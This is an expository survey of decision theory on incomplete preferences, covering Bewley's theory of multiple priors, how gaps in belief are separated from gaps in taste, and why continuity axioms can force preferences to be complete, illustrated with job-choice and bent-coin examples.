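| has nothing, may buy the ticket | buys below 4 | buys below 4 |
| has the ticket, may sell it | sells above 6 | sells above 4 |
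| will lose 10 on tails, may buy insurance | buys below 4 | buys below 6 |
| has nothing at stake, may sell the insurance | sells above 6 | sells above 6 |

Bewley considered insurance the best test, because only his theory predicts that the person at risk offers less than an uninvolved seller asks. He cited a 1985 experiment by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that found such a spread, but acknowledged other explanations. Ellsberg's experiments, in which people avoided bets with unknown probabilities, fit the worst-prior rule. Bewley thought they neither supported nor contradicted his own theory, which leaves those choices undetermined.

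Gilboa and colleagues call Caution much more demanding than Consistency. If the priors range from 0.01 to 0.99, the agent would take a sure 0.11 over the ticket, although the ticket is worth more at nearly every prior. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026, *Ever since Ellsberg*) analysed an experiment in which people chose among bets with partly unknown probabilities and showed only mild aversion to ambiguity on average. Without Caution, ≿^ can use any closed and convex subset of the original priors. If the subset runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the ticket is worth 4.50. If ≿^ satisfies full independence, the subset contains a single prior, and the agent maximizes expected utility.

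### Several sets of priors

In Bewley's theory, an agent's preference for f over g must hold under every prior. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper introduced justifiable preferences in 2011, under which an agent weakly prefers f to g if *some* prior gives f at least as high an expected utility. These preferences are complete but may not be transitive, like those of the job agent with all its functions in a single coalition.

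Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study generalized Bewley preferences, a class that includes both Bewley and justifiable preferences. The agent has a collection of sets of priors, and each set can be thought of as belonging to a different adviser. The agent weakly prefers f to g if, for at least one adviser, f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every prior in that adviser's set. With one adviser, this is Bewley's theory. If each adviser has a single prior, the preferences are justifiable. Generalized Bewley preferences need not be complete or transitive. Their structure resembles the coalitions of utility functions that Hara, Ok and Riella used for risk.

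Nakamura and Yanagita weaken transitivity to what they call constant-bound transitivity: if a sure outcome x is weakly preferred to an act, and the act is weakly preferred to a sure outcome y, then x must be weakly preferred to y. Two pairs of advisers show how this condition differs from completeness:

| Advisers' ranges for heads | Ticket ≿ sum | Sum ≿ ticket | Sums between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
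| 0.3–0.5 and 0.4–0.6 | up to 4 | from 5 | gap |
| 0.3–0.4 and 0.5–0.6 | up to 5 | from 4 | indifference |

The second pair makes the preferences complete, but the agent then weakly prefers 4 to the ticket and the ticket to 5, which violates constant-bound transitivity. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that this condition holds exactly when every two advisers share a prior. Completeness holds exactly when there is no act and number for which every adviser has some priors that put the act's expected utility above the number and others that put it below. For the coin, this means that no probability may lie strictly inside every adviser's range.

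With only two states, an agent that satisfies both conditions must have a single prior. With more states, it can satisfy both and still violate full transitivity. Within the class, only Bewley's original preferences are fully transitive.

Variational Bewley preferences instead replace the sharp boundary of the set of priors with a function that allows degrees of ambiguity. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) notes that they too are transitive only when they reduce to Bewley's.

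## Separating gaps in belief from gaps in taste

The job agent's gaps come from its tastes and the coin agent's come from its beliefs, but many choices involve both. Someone who could leave a steady job for a start-up may not know how likely the start-up is to succeed, or how to weigh the freedom it would give her against the lost pay. If she has no preference, knowing why is useful, because market research could help only with her doubts about the start-up's chances.

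### Acts that isolate beliefs and tastes

Theorists usually study this problem with the acts that Bewley borrowed from Anscombe and Aumann, which give a lottery in each state of the world. As Duarte explains, Anscombe and Aumann compared the lotteries to roulette, which has known odds, and the acts to horse races, which don't. Their 1963 theorem covers complete preferences that satisfy independence, continuity and state-independence. State-independence means that if the agent prefers one lottery to another outright, it also prefers it when the choice makes a difference in only one state (unless the agent is certain that this state won't occur). An agent with such preferences has exactly one prior and one utility function, up to the choice of zero point and unit. Without completeness, we get sets of priors and utility functions, and we have to work out how they combine.

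Suppose an agent is unsure both about the bent coin and about the weight on pay. It gives heads a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, and it puts a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 on pay. If the (10, 10) job B and the (0, 0) job W again have utilities 1 and 0, the law job L has a utility of 0.32 or 0.48. There are four combinations of a prior and a utility, and they give these expected utilities:

| Act | heads 0.4, L 0.32 | heads 0.4, L 0.48 | heads 0.6, L 0.32 | heads 0.6, L 0.48 |
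|---|---|---|---|---|
| L for certain | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| B if heads, W if tails | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| L if heads, W if tails | 0.128 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.288 |

An act that gives the same lottery in every state isolates tastes, because its value doesn't depend on the prior. The agent can't rank L against a 40% chance of B, and no information about the coin could change that. A bet between two fixed prizes isolates beliefs. Both utility functions assign 1 to B and 0 to W, so the expected utility of the bet on heads equals the probability of heads. Comparing this bet with known chances of B reveals that the agent's probabilities for heads range from 0.4 to 0.6, as it would for the coin agent.

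The value of the act that gives L if heads and W if tails depends on both the probability of heads and the utility of L. The agent has a gap between this act and a 16% chance of B. If it settled on the higher utility for L, it would prefer the act at either prior. If it settled on the lower one, the gap would remain, and would come only from the unsettled probability of heads. Similarly, if the agent learned more about the coin, the gap would close if heads had probability 0.6 and persist if it had probability 0.4. So a particular gap can't always be attributed to beliefs or to tastes.

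### Which prior goes with which utility function

The agent in the table pairs every prior with every utility function. Suppose instead that the preferences belong to a household of two people, Ida and Sam. Ida gives heads a probability of 0.4 and L a utility of 0.32, while Sam gives heads a probability of 0.6 and L a utility of 0.48. The household prefers one act to another when both Ida and Sam do, so its preferences depend only on the outer two columns of the table.

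The household prefers the bet on heads to the law job, because the bet is ahead by 0.08 for Ida and by 0.12 for Sam. The agent that considers all four combinations has a gap between the two options, because the law job is ahead if heads has probability 0.4 and L has a utility of 0.48, a combination that nobody in the household holds.

But the household and the agent have the same preferences among constant acts, and the same preferences between bets on the coin and known chances of the same prizes. The tests that isolate beliefs and tastes therefore identify the priors and the utility functions, but not which prior goes with which utility function. A single person could resemble the household if her opinions about facts and values were connected, for example if she put more weight on pay whenever she felt optimistic about her chances.

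The agent that uses every combination follows a simple rule, which the household violates. Given a prior, an act reduces to the average of its lotteries across the states, weighted by that prior. The agent prefers one act to another exactly when, at every prior in its set, it prefers the lottery that the first act reduces to over the lottery that the second reduces to. At a prior of 0.4 on heads, the bet on heads reduces to a 40% chance of B, which the agent can't rank against L, so it has no preference between the bet and L.

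Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, says that sets allowing every combination of probabilities and utilities arise naturally when someone assesses the two separately, as often happens in practice, but that this form "lacks a compelling axiomatic basis". Sets of particular probability-utility pairs are more general, and they can describe a group whose members each have their own beliefs and values.

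### No compromise between two people

Sets of pairs are harder to handle mathematically. The theorem in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, that best explains why concerns two people who have different priors and different utility functions but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. If a third person has complete preferences of Anscombe and Aumann's kind and shares every strict preference on which the two agree, then the third person must have the same prior and utility function as one of them.

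A natural compromise between Ida and Sam would give heads a probability of 0.5 and L a utility of 0.4, but this reverses some preferences they share. For example, suppose act F gives L if heads and a 20% chance of B if tails, with W otherwise, and act G gives a 61% chance of B if heads, with W otherwise.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| Sam | 0.368 | 0.366 |
| Compromise | 0.300 | 0.305 |

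To see why this happens, we can write a person's prior p and utility function u as a single list of numbers, v(s, c) = p(s)u(c), one for each prize c in each state s. An act's expected utility is linear in these numbers. So if we average Ida's list and Sam's, the result respects every preference that they share. But the average isn't the list of any prior and utility function:

| | Ida | Sam | Average |
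|---|---|---|---|
| B if heads | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B if tails | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| L if heads | 0.128 | 0.288 | 0.208 |
| L if tails | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

If we read the first two rows as probabilities, the averaged list gives heads a probability of 0.5. The law job must then have a utility of 0.208/0.5 = 0.416 if the coin lands heads and 0.192/0.5 = 0.384 if it lands tails. Someone with these values would care more about the law job after heads than after tails. An average of two pairs is a pair only if the two share a prior or a utility function.

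The set of pairs that fits the household's preferences therefore contains only two points and isn't convex. The proofs of Dubra and colleagues' taste-only theorem and Bewley's belief-only theorem separate a point from a convex set, so they don't apply directly here. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead complete the preferences one act at a time. For each act, they find the range of chances of the best prize that it could be worth given the preferences so far, choose a value in that range, and add an indifference between the act and that chance. They show that each step preserves the axioms and that varying the choices yields every utility function that fits the original preferences.

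Their axioms require strict preference to be transitive and to satisfy independence. They also include a continuity axiom for sequences of acts. Suppose the agent prefers each act Mₙ to Hₙ, and the sequences converge to M and H. The agent need not prefer M to H. But if it prefers some act N to M, it must also prefer N to H, and if it prefers H to some act J, it must also prefer M to J. These axioms yield a convex set of lists v(s, c), including averaged lists such as the one above, in which a prize's utility can depend on the state.

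### The problem of state-dependent utility

Whether we can tell beliefs from tastes depends on how we treat utilities that vary with the state of the world. Suppose a football supporter is certain that her team has a 50% chance of winning a match, and that money is worth 1.2 times its usual value to her after a win and 0.8 times after a defeat. A ticket that pays 10 if the team wins is worth 0.5 × 1.2 × 10 = 6 to her. She bets exactly like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks the team has a 60% chance of winning.

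Seidenfeld and colleagues show more generally that even a complete preference over acts fits every prior that gives positive probability to the same states, as long as utilities may vary with the state. The state-independence axiom guarantees only that one of these priors goes with a utility function that is the same in every state. Anscombe and Aumann, like Savage, treat this prior as the agent's belief. Seidenfeld and colleagues are "not satisfied with a conventional resolution", because they think some people's utilities do depend on the state. Nau agrees that we cannot test this convention using preferences alone.

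The same ambiguity affects gaps. Suppose the supporter is still certain that the chance is 50%, but can't decide whether money would be worth more to her after a win or after a defeat. She considers every factor from 0.8 to 1.2 for a win, with the two factors always adding up to 2. Her preferences match those of someone whose probability of a win ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, but all her indecision is in her tastes. So a bet between two fixed prizes isolates beliefs only if we assume that the prizes matter equally in every state. That is safe for small sums of money bet on a bent coin, but not for bets on the bettor's own health or the fate of a person she loves.

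Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, treat states and outcomes as part of the agent's own picture of the problem. Their theorems for incomplete preferences use a set of priors and a set of utility functions, and often one of the sets needs only a single member.

Even if we accept the convention, it can be hard to enforce. Nau describes an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues in which the preferences satisfy all their axioms but fit no pair. We can reproduce it with Ida, who is indifferent between L and a 32% chance of B, and Sam, who is indifferent between L and a 48% chance. Suppose the household also strictly prefers L to the 32% chance, and the 48% chance to L. Neither Ida's pair nor Sam's fits these new preferences, and no other pair fits the old ones. Only the lists strictly between theirs remain. These all have state-dependent utilities, but some depend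 on the state very little. For example, a list made of 99% Ida's numbers and 1% Sam's gives L a utility of about 0.322 after heads and 0.321 after tails. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore add two axioms that give a representation by priors and nearly state-independent utilities, meaning that with high probability the state changes a lottery's utility by no more than some small amount.

Nau avoids such cases by starting from weak preferences that are preserved in the limit. To say that the household prefers L to a 32% chance, we then have to include a margin, for example by saying that it weakly prefers L to a 33% chance. This excludes Ida, and the state-independence axiom then leaves only Sam. If we also exclude Sam with a similar margin at the other end, the axioms become inconsistent.

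### Nau's stronger axiom

Nau's theorems assume finitely many states and prizes, including a best and a worst prize. He shows that if a preorder satisfies independence and continuity and ranks the best prize strictly above the worst, a closed convex set of lists v(s, c) represents it. If preferences are complete, adding state-independence leaves a single list, which combines a prior with a utility function. If they are incomplete, state-independence guarantees only that the set contains at least one list of this kind. The set may also contain lists that are not averages of lists of this kind.

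His example has three states. An act X gives the worst prize in state 1, a prize c in state 2 and the best prize in state 3. The agent thinks that each state has a probability of at least 0.1, and it weakly prefers X to a 50% chance of the best prize. It also thinks that X is enough of an improvement on that 50% chance to make up for either of two further changes:

- in state 1, getting c in place of a 90% chance of the best prize;
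- in state 2, getting a 10% chance of the best prize in place of c.

If c has the same utility in every state, at least one of these changes is a loss, because c can't be worth both at least 0.9 and at most 0.1. X must therefore be strictly better than a 50% chance of the best prize, and Nau calculates that X is worth at least a 56.4% chance under every pair that fits the agent's preferences. If the utility of c can depend on the state, c could be worth 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, and then neither change is a loss.

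The usual state-independence axiom doesn't rule this out. It requires an agent that prefers one lottery to another in one state to do so in every state. But this agent has no useful preference about c in any single state, since it compares c with chances of the best prize only as part of a larger package that includes X. If its preferences were complete, it would always make a single-state comparison to which the axiom could apply.

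Nau's stronger axiom also applies to packages. Suppose that a change is an improvement, and that it remains one when the agent also swaps one fixed lottery for another if event E happens. Then it must remain an improvement if the agent instead makes the swap when event F happens, with the size of the swap multiplied by p/q. Here p is the lowest probability that the agent gives to E, which must be positive, and q is the highest that it gives to F. This factor ensures that the swap does no more expected harm under F than it did under E. In the example, one round of the axiom raises the lowest value of X from 50% to 54%, and further rounds bring it close to 56.4%.

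With this axiom in place of ordinary state-independence, the preferences satisfy Nau's conditions if and only if a set of pairs represents them. Given some of an agent's preferences, we can work out what else it should prefer by finding every pair that fits them and looking for the comparisons on which all these pairs agree.

Nau also discusses Seidenfeld's suggestion that if the axioms don't allow the agent to weakly prefer a 55% chance of the best prize to X, then it should strictly prefer X. This rule would make the stronger axiom unnecessary. But it is a substantial demand on an agent with incomplete preferences, because ruling out a preference for the gamble would ordinarily still allow the agent to have no preference between the two. The best argument for the rule is that every way of completing the agent's preferences in line with the axioms ranks X above the gamble.

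### Putting all the gaps in one place

Other theorems restrict where the gaps can be. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, prove that, given independence and continuity, preferences satisfy a partial completeness condition exactly when they fit a model with either many priors and one utility function or one prior and many utility functions.

If an agent satisfies this condition and has a gap between the law job and a 40% chance of B, its tastes are incomplete, so it must have a precise probability for every event, even an election or a war it knows nothing about. It is hard to see why indecision about careers should make someone's beliefs precise. The theorem is more plausible as a test of which model to use than as an account of rationality. If we find one gap among constant acts and another between a bet and a known chance of the same prizes, neither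 model is adequate.

Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, allow gaps in both belief and taste. They give two sets of axioms for representations with many priors and many utility functions, then strengthen the axioms to obtain models with gaps only in belief or only in taste. When the representation pairs every prior with every utility function, the agent strictly prefers f to g if and only if f has higher expected utility under every pair.

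Tastes are complete in this model when strict preference among constant acts is negatively transitive, meaning that if the agent prefers x to y, then for any third lottery z it prefers x to z or z to y. The job agent violates this condition because it prefers the better-paid law job to L, but prefers neither the better-paid job to the teaching job T nor T to L. When the condition holds, one utility function is enough and the model reduces to Bewley's theory.

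Beliefs are complete when the set of priors has one member. The agent is then indifferent between any act and the lottery that the act reduces to under that prior, whatever the agent's tastes. For example, if it is certain that the coin is fair, it is indifferent between getting L if heads and W if tails, and a lottery that gives L or W with equal probability.

*On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (Riella 2015) characterizes the general model and the single-prior model using a preorder instead of strict preference. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (Rudloff and Ulus 2020) compares what several of the other theorems assume about states and prizes.

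| Theorem | Setting | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Seidenfeld and colleagues | strict preference, finitely many states, countably many prizes | priors paired with nearly state-independent utility functions |
| Nau | weak preference, finitely many states and prizes | a set of prior and utility pairs |
| Ok and colleagues | finitely many states, compact metric space of prizes | many priors with one utility function, or one prior with many |
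| Galaabaatar and Karni | strict preference, finitely many states and prizes | many priors and many utility functions |
| Riella | weak preference | many priors and many utility functions, or one prior with many utility functions |

For some purposes it makes little difference whether every prior is paired with every utility function. Rudloff and Ulus calculate the prices at which an agent with incomplete preferences would buy or sell a financial asset, and they say their main results hold either way. But the choice matters for Ida and Sam, because using every combination would erase their shared preference for the bet over the law job.

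### Measuring incompleteness

Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, turn the tests that isolate beliefs and tastes into measurements. To measure how incomplete an agent's beliefs about an event are, they compare a bet on the event with lotteries that have the same two prizes and known chances of winning. The measure is the width of the range of chances at which the agent prefers neither the bet nor the lottery, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the bent coin. They prove that if each of the agent's priors is paired with each of its utility functions, this measure equals the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities the agent gives to the event, whatever the prizes and the agent's attitudes to risk.

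The measure for tastes is the length of the range of sure sums of money that the agent can't rank against a given lottery. Suppose the agent's utility functions are u(x) = x, u(x) = √x and all mixtures of the two. A 50% chance of 100 is worth 50 under u(x) = x and 25 under u(x) = √x, so the measure is 25. For small risks, the measure is approximately half the lottery's variance times the difference between the highest and lowest levels of risk aversion among the utility functions.

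Karni and Vierø's overall measure is the width of the range of sure sums that the agent can't rank against a bet on an uncertain event. If this agent gives heads a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, a ticket that pays 100 on heads is worth between 16 (by u(x) = √x at 0.4) and 60 (by u(x) = x at 0.6), so the overall measure is 44. Beliefs contribute 20 of this, which is the belief measure times the stake of 100. Attitudes to risk contribute the other 24, which is the largest discount for risk at the lowest probability (40 − 16 = 24) minus the smallest discount at the highest probability (60 − 60 = 0).

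This second part isn't a pure measure of taste. An agent whose only utility function is √x has complete tastes and values the ticket at between 16 and 36, a range of 20. If its utility function is instead the cube root of x, it values the ticket at between 6.4 and 21.6, a range of 15.2, although its beliefs are the same. The more risk-averse agent has a smaller range because it discounts the ticket more at the higher probability. This effect nearly disappears when the stakes are small enough. If the ticket pays 101 on heads and 100 on tails, the agent with both kinds of utility function values it at between about 100.399 and 100.6. Almost all of that range of about 0.201 is due to beliefs.

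They also call one agent's beliefs about an event more incomplete than another's if the first agent is undecided between the event and every known chance that leaves the second undecided. An agent with the range 0.4 to 0.6 for heads therefore has more incomplete beliefs than one with the range 0.45 to 0.55. The definition doesn't rank the first agent against one with the range 0.7 to 0.8, although comparing the lengths of the ranges would.

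These measures apply to one event at a time, so they don't capture every gap. In Bewley's election example, the two agents have the same belief measure for every event, but only one has a gap between a ticket on candidate A and a ticket on candidate B.

Karni and Vierø use a portfolio problem to show what the measures predict. Suppose a risk-averse agent owns equal numbers of two securities, one that pays 1 on heads and another that pays 1 on tails. It can keep this balanced portfolio, without passing up anything it prefers, whenever the price of the heads security is between 0.4/0.6 (about 0.67) and 0.6/0.4 (1.5) times the price of the tails security. Tastes don't affect this range because the agent has the same wealth in both states, so every utility function gives an extra unit of money the same value in each. How far the agent may move from the balanced portfolio also depends on its tastes.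 Greater incompleteness of both kinds never shrinks the set of portfolios it might choose, and can make its behaviour harder to predict.

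## When continuity axioms force preferences to be complete

Theories of incomplete preferences use two kinds of continuity. Dubra and colleagues, Nau, and Gilboa and colleagues use conditions such as mixture continuity, which preserve weak preference in the limit. Bewley, and later Galaabaatar and Karni, use conditions such as the Archimedean axiom, which require a strict preference to survive small enough changes. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, found that almost every theory they knew of used one kind or the other. The exceptions, Aumann's theorem and that of Seidenfeld and colleagues, use weaker conditions. For lotteries, if an agent's preferences form a preorder, include at least one strict preference, and satisfy both mixture continuity and the Archimedean axiom, they must be complete.

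### The edge of a gap

The job agent strictly prefers a job that scores (7, 2) to M, the plain (3.5, 3.5) job, because the (7, 2) job ties with M at w = 0.3, where both are worth 3.5, and is worth 5.5 at w = 0.7. Mixing in a chance ε of the law job L, which scores (6, 2), lowers the value at w = 0.3 to 3.5 − 0.3ε, which is less than M, but the mixture is still worth much more than M at w = 0.7. So any chance of L, however small, turns the preference into a gap, and the Archimedean axiom fails.

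We could try to repair this by changing how the agent compares (7, 2) with M. Take a lottery that gives an (8, 2) job with probability α and L otherwise. At w = 0.3 it is worth 3.2 + 0.6α, and at w = 0.7 it is always ahead of M. The agent therefore prefers the lottery to M when α is above ½ and has a gap between them when α is below ½. At α = ½ the expected scores are exactly (7, 2), and every possible comparison with M breaks an axiom:

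- If the agent strictly prefers the lottery, the preference disappears at any lower α, which violates the Archimedean axiom.
- If the agent has a gap, mixture continuity fails, because the agent prefers the lottery at every higher α and so should weakly prefer it at ½.
- If the agent strictly prefers M, both axioms fail, because the slightest extra chance of the (8, 2) job reverses the preference.
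- If the agent is indifferent, independence closes the gap between L and M. Since (8, 2) is better than M, an even chance of (8, 2) or M is also better than M. It is therefore better than an even chance of (8, 2) or L, which is only as good as M. Cancelling the shared chance of (8, 2) leaves a preference for M over L.

The argument generalizes to any preorder that satisfies independence. Suppose an agent prefers p to q and has a gap between a and b. Let x be an even chance of b or p, let y be an even chance of b or q, and let z be an even chance of a or q. By independence, the agent prefers x to y and has a gap between z and y. As α falls from 1 to 0, the mixture xαz changes from an option better than y to one that the agent can't rank against y. By mixture continuity, there is a lowest α at which the agent still weakly prefers the mixture to y. The preference can't be strict there, because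 by the Archimedean axiom it would then also hold at a slightly lower α. So the agent is indifferent at that point, and by independence it prefers y to z, which contradicts the gap between z and y.

McCarthy and Mikkola prove the result for any convex set, of any dimension, by a similar argument about the cone of improvements. They also show that for an agent with at least one strict preference, any two of mixture continuity, the Archimedean axiom and completeness imply the third. Aumann had noticed much of this in 1962, when he claimed without proof that the two continuity axioms together allow options to be incomparable only if they have no common superior or inferior.

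### Schmeidler's theorem

The clash also arises without lotteries. In *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, Schmeidler (1971) proved a version for any set of options with a notion of nearness. A set of options is closed if it contains all its limits, and open if the options outside it form a closed set. A space is connected if we can't divide it into two non-empty open sets that don't overlap. In a connected space, the only sets that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole space. The plane of possible pay and meaning scores is connected, but a list of five separate jobs is not.

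The theorem assumes that the preferences form a preorder on a connected space, with at least one strict preference, and that for every option x:

1. the options weakly preferred to x form a closed set, and so do the options to which x is weakly preferred;
2. the options strictly preferred to x form an open set, and so do the options to which x is strictly preferred.

Such preferences are complete. Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, separate the proof into two steps.

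The covering step shows that if x ≻ y, then every option is either worse than x or better than y. The set of options z with x ≻ z or z ≻ y is open because it is the union of two open sets. It equals the set of options z with x ≿ z or z ≿ y. For instance, if x ≿ z without x ≻ z, then z is as good as x and therefore better than y. The set is therefore also closed, as the union of two closed sets. It contains x, so it isn't empty, and because the space is connected, it must be the whole space.

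The splitting step shows that if x and y are incomparable, no option is worse than both and none is better than both. The set of options z with x ≻ z and y ≻ z is open. It is also closed, because it equals the set of options with x ≿ z and y ≿ z. If a z in this second set were at least as good as x, then y ≿ z would give y ≿ x, and x and y would be comparable. Since the option space is connected and the set doesn't contain x, the set is empty. The same reasoning applies to options better than both.

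Suppose that p ≻ q and that a and b are in a gap. By the covering step, either a ≻ q or p ≻ a. If a ≻ q, the covering step applied to a and q gives a ≻ b or b ≻ q. The gap excludes a ≻ b, so q is worse than both a and b, which contradicts the splitting step. If p ≻ a, the symmetric argument makes p better than both, which is also a contradiction. So there is no gap.

The splitting step fails for the job agent's preferences. The agent has a gap between L and M and prefers many jobs to both. The set of these jobs includes the (7, 2) job but not a (6.99, 2) job, so it isn't open. The step also fails for the cautious agent, which needs a strict advantage at every weight. That agent prefers (7.01, 2) to both L and M but has a gap between (7, 2) and M, so its set of jobs better than both L and M is open but not closed.

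Giarlotta and Watson show that choosing a different notion of nearness, which Schmeidler's theorem seems to take as given, doesn't help us keep both conditions. We can let the preferences determine which sets are open by declaring open only the sets that Schmeidler's conditions require, along with their unions and finite intersections. If the agent has both a strict preference and a gap, this space is disconnected, and so is any other space that meets the conditions.

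Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, prove a converse, that a space is connected if every transitive relation on it that meets Schmeidler's continuity conditions and includes a strict preference is complete. To see why connectedness matters, suppose two cities each offer a continuous range of jobs. An agent prefers any job in one city to any job in the other, but can't rank any two different jobs in the same city. The jobs strictly preferred to a job in the worse city are all the jobs in the better one, and this set is both open and closed. Schmeidler's continuity conditions all hold, although the agent's preferences are incomplete.

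They also show that on a connected space we can drop the transitivity assumption if the agent is never indifferent between two different options. The continuity conditions and at least one strict preference then imply that its preferences are complete and transitive.

### Dropping independence

In 2011 Juan Dubra applied Schmeidler's theorem to lotteries over a finite set of prizes. He used independence to show that mixture continuity and the Archimedean axiom imply Schmeidler's conditions, so completeness follows (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık 2018, *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*). In 2015 Edi Karni and Zvi Safra reached the same conclusion from weaker assumptions, such as betweenness, which requires a mixture of two ranked options to rank between them.

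Galaabaatar and colleagues drop independence and betweenness. They also replace transitivity with two weaker conditions. Indifference must be transitive, and replacing an option with an equally good one must not change a strict preference. If preferences satisfy these conditions and both continuity axioms, and at least one preference is strict, they are complete and fully transitive.

Their proof follows Schmeidler's method but needs no notion of nearness among the options, only the fact that the mixing probabilities from 0 to 1 form a connected interval. Suppose that x and y are in a gap and z is worse than both. When the chance of x in a mixture of x and z is 0, the mixture is z, so x and y are both strictly better than it. When the chance is 1, the mixture is x, and y is not even weakly preferred to x. But the set of probabilities at which x and y are both strictly better than the mixture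 is both open and closed, so it can't include 0 and exclude 1.

Preferences can remain incomplete if we weaken the Archimedean axiom instead. Some theorists require only that an agent who prefers x to y still prefer x when it comes with a small enough chance of something worse than y. McCarthy and Mikkola prove that under independence, this axiom and mixture continuity allow incomplete preferences only if comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can rank x against y and y against z, it can rank x against z. For example, an agent might prefer the higher-paid of two equally meaningful jobs but be unable to rank jobs that differ in meaning. Comparability is transitive for this agent because its jobs fall into separate classes, one for each level of meaning, and it can rank any two jobs in the same class.

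This leaves little room for ordinary gaps in preference. McCarthy and Mikkola point out that someone who can't choose between two options can usually imagine a third that is better than both. The job agent prefers a (10, 10) job to both L and the teaching job T, so it violates even the weaker Archimedean axiom. It prefers the (7, 2) job to M and M to a (0, 0) job, but it no longer prefers the (7, 2) job to M if there is any chance of getting the (0, 0) job instead.

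### Keeping one axiom

A theory with gaps therefore has to decide what happens at their edges. The job agent keeps weak preference closed, and the cautious agent keeps strict preference open:

| | Job agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers x to y when | x is worth at least as much at every weight and more at some | x is worth more at every weight |
| The (7, 2) job against M | strict preference | gap |
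| Axiom that fails | Archimedean | mixture continuity |
| An even chance of L or T against a (4, 4) job | indifference | no strict preference |
| Theories of this kind | Dubra and colleagues, Nau | Bewley, Galaabaatar and Karni |

Galaabaatar and colleagues, following the economist Georgios Gerasimou, call preferences like the job agent's fragile because some strict preferences have gaps arbitrarily close to them. They call preferences like the cautious agent's flimsy because some gaps have rankings arbitrarily close to them. Not every preference or gap is this sensitive. The job agent's preference for (8, 2) over M survives up to a one-half chance of L, and the cautious agent's gap between L and M survives small changes to either job.

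If we start with a closed weak preference, it determines which options the agent is indifferent between. If we start with strict preference, as Bewley does, we know only when the agent prefers neither of two options. For example, an even chance of L or T and a (4, 4) job are both worth 4 at every weight, and the cautious agent prefers neither to the other. Its strict preferences are consistent with either indifference or a gap between them, so we need a further assumption to decide.

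Sweetening doesn't decide it either, because the cautious agent would prefer whichever option we improved, however slightly. At the edge of a gap, though, the result depends on which option we sweeten. If we raise the (7, 2) job's pay at all, the cautious agent prefers it to M, but if we instead raise M to (3.51, 3.51), the agent still has no preference. An indifferent agent would have preferred the improved option in both cases, so this is a gap.

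We can also keep weak preference closed and strict preference open by changing how the two are related. Giarlotta and Watson report that Karni showed in 2011 that incompleteness is compatible with every continuity condition under some nonstandard definitions of weak preference. Under one such definition, x is weakly preferred to y when everything strictly preferred to x is also strictly preferred to y. The cautious agent then keeps its strict preferences but has the same weak preferences as the job agent, so it is indifferent between the even chance of L or T and the (4, 4) job.

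The drawback is that this allows a fifth relation between options. The agent weakly prefers (7, 2) to M and doesn't weakly prefer M to (7, 2), but it doesn't strictly prefer (7, 2). The covering step of Schmeidler's proof assumed that this couldn't happen. I find it hard to say what such an attitude would be, other than a way of recording that the agent's reasons for (7, 2) are only just strong enough to support the weak preference.

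### How far comparability spreads

When both axioms hold, a single strict preference is enough to make every pair comparable. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) studies how much of this remains when only weak preference is closed. It focuses on maximal domains, which are sets of options that the agent can rank completely and that can't be enlarged without including an incomparable pair. Preferences are called connected if every maximal domain is topologically connected.

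Suppose that jobs can have any scores from 0 to 10. Each of the job agent's maximal domains is then a curve from (0, 0) to (10, 10) along which every step is an improvement. One of these curves goes from (0, 0) to L, then to (7, 2), and then to (10, 10). Another reaches (7, 2) through M. The agent can rank any two jobs on the same curve, but it can't rank L against M, although their curves merge at (7, 2). Schmeidler's splitting step rules out this kind of merging. It can happen here because the agent's strict preference is not open, although its weak preference is closed.

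Preferences are connected if any two options the agent can rank belong to a topologically connected set in which the agent can rank every pair. Gorno and Rivello prove that closed weak preferences can be connected only if they have no jumps, where a jump is a strict preference for x over y with no option ranked strictly between them. The converse also assumes that the space is compact and that each set of equally good options is connected. The preferences over lotteries that Dubra and colleagues represent meet all these conditions, so they are connected.

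Closed preferences over sure options may not behave this way. In one of Gorno and Rivello's examples, the options are the numbers from −1 to 1, and the agent weakly prefers x to y when both 1 − x² and x − x² are at least as high for x as for y. It prefers 1 to −1, because the first function is 0 for both, while the second is 0 for 1 and −2 for −1. But the first function is above 0 for every number strictly between them, so none of those numbers is worse than 1, and no option ranks between 1 and −1 in the agent's preferences.

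### Whether continuity justifies completeness

If rationality requires both continuity axioms, these theorems give an argument that rational preferences are complete. McCarthy and Mikkola mention this as one of several possible responses. They also suggest that the conflict between continuity and incompleteness could count against independence, but Galaabaatar and colleagues show that preferences must still be complete without independence.

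The argument needs a reason to accept both axioms. McCarthy and Mikkola say that each axiom rules out infinitely small differences in value. This is a good reason when preferences are complete, because then an agent that violates the axioms treats some good as infinitely more important than another. An example is the agent that puts pay first and uses meaning only to break ties. But the job agent values jobs with ordinary numbers at each weight, and a point of pay is always worth a finite amount of meaning. Its preference for (7, 2) over M is fragile because the advantage shrinks to zero at one weight. So someone can reject infinitely small values and have no reason to require both axioms of an agent with incomplete preferences.

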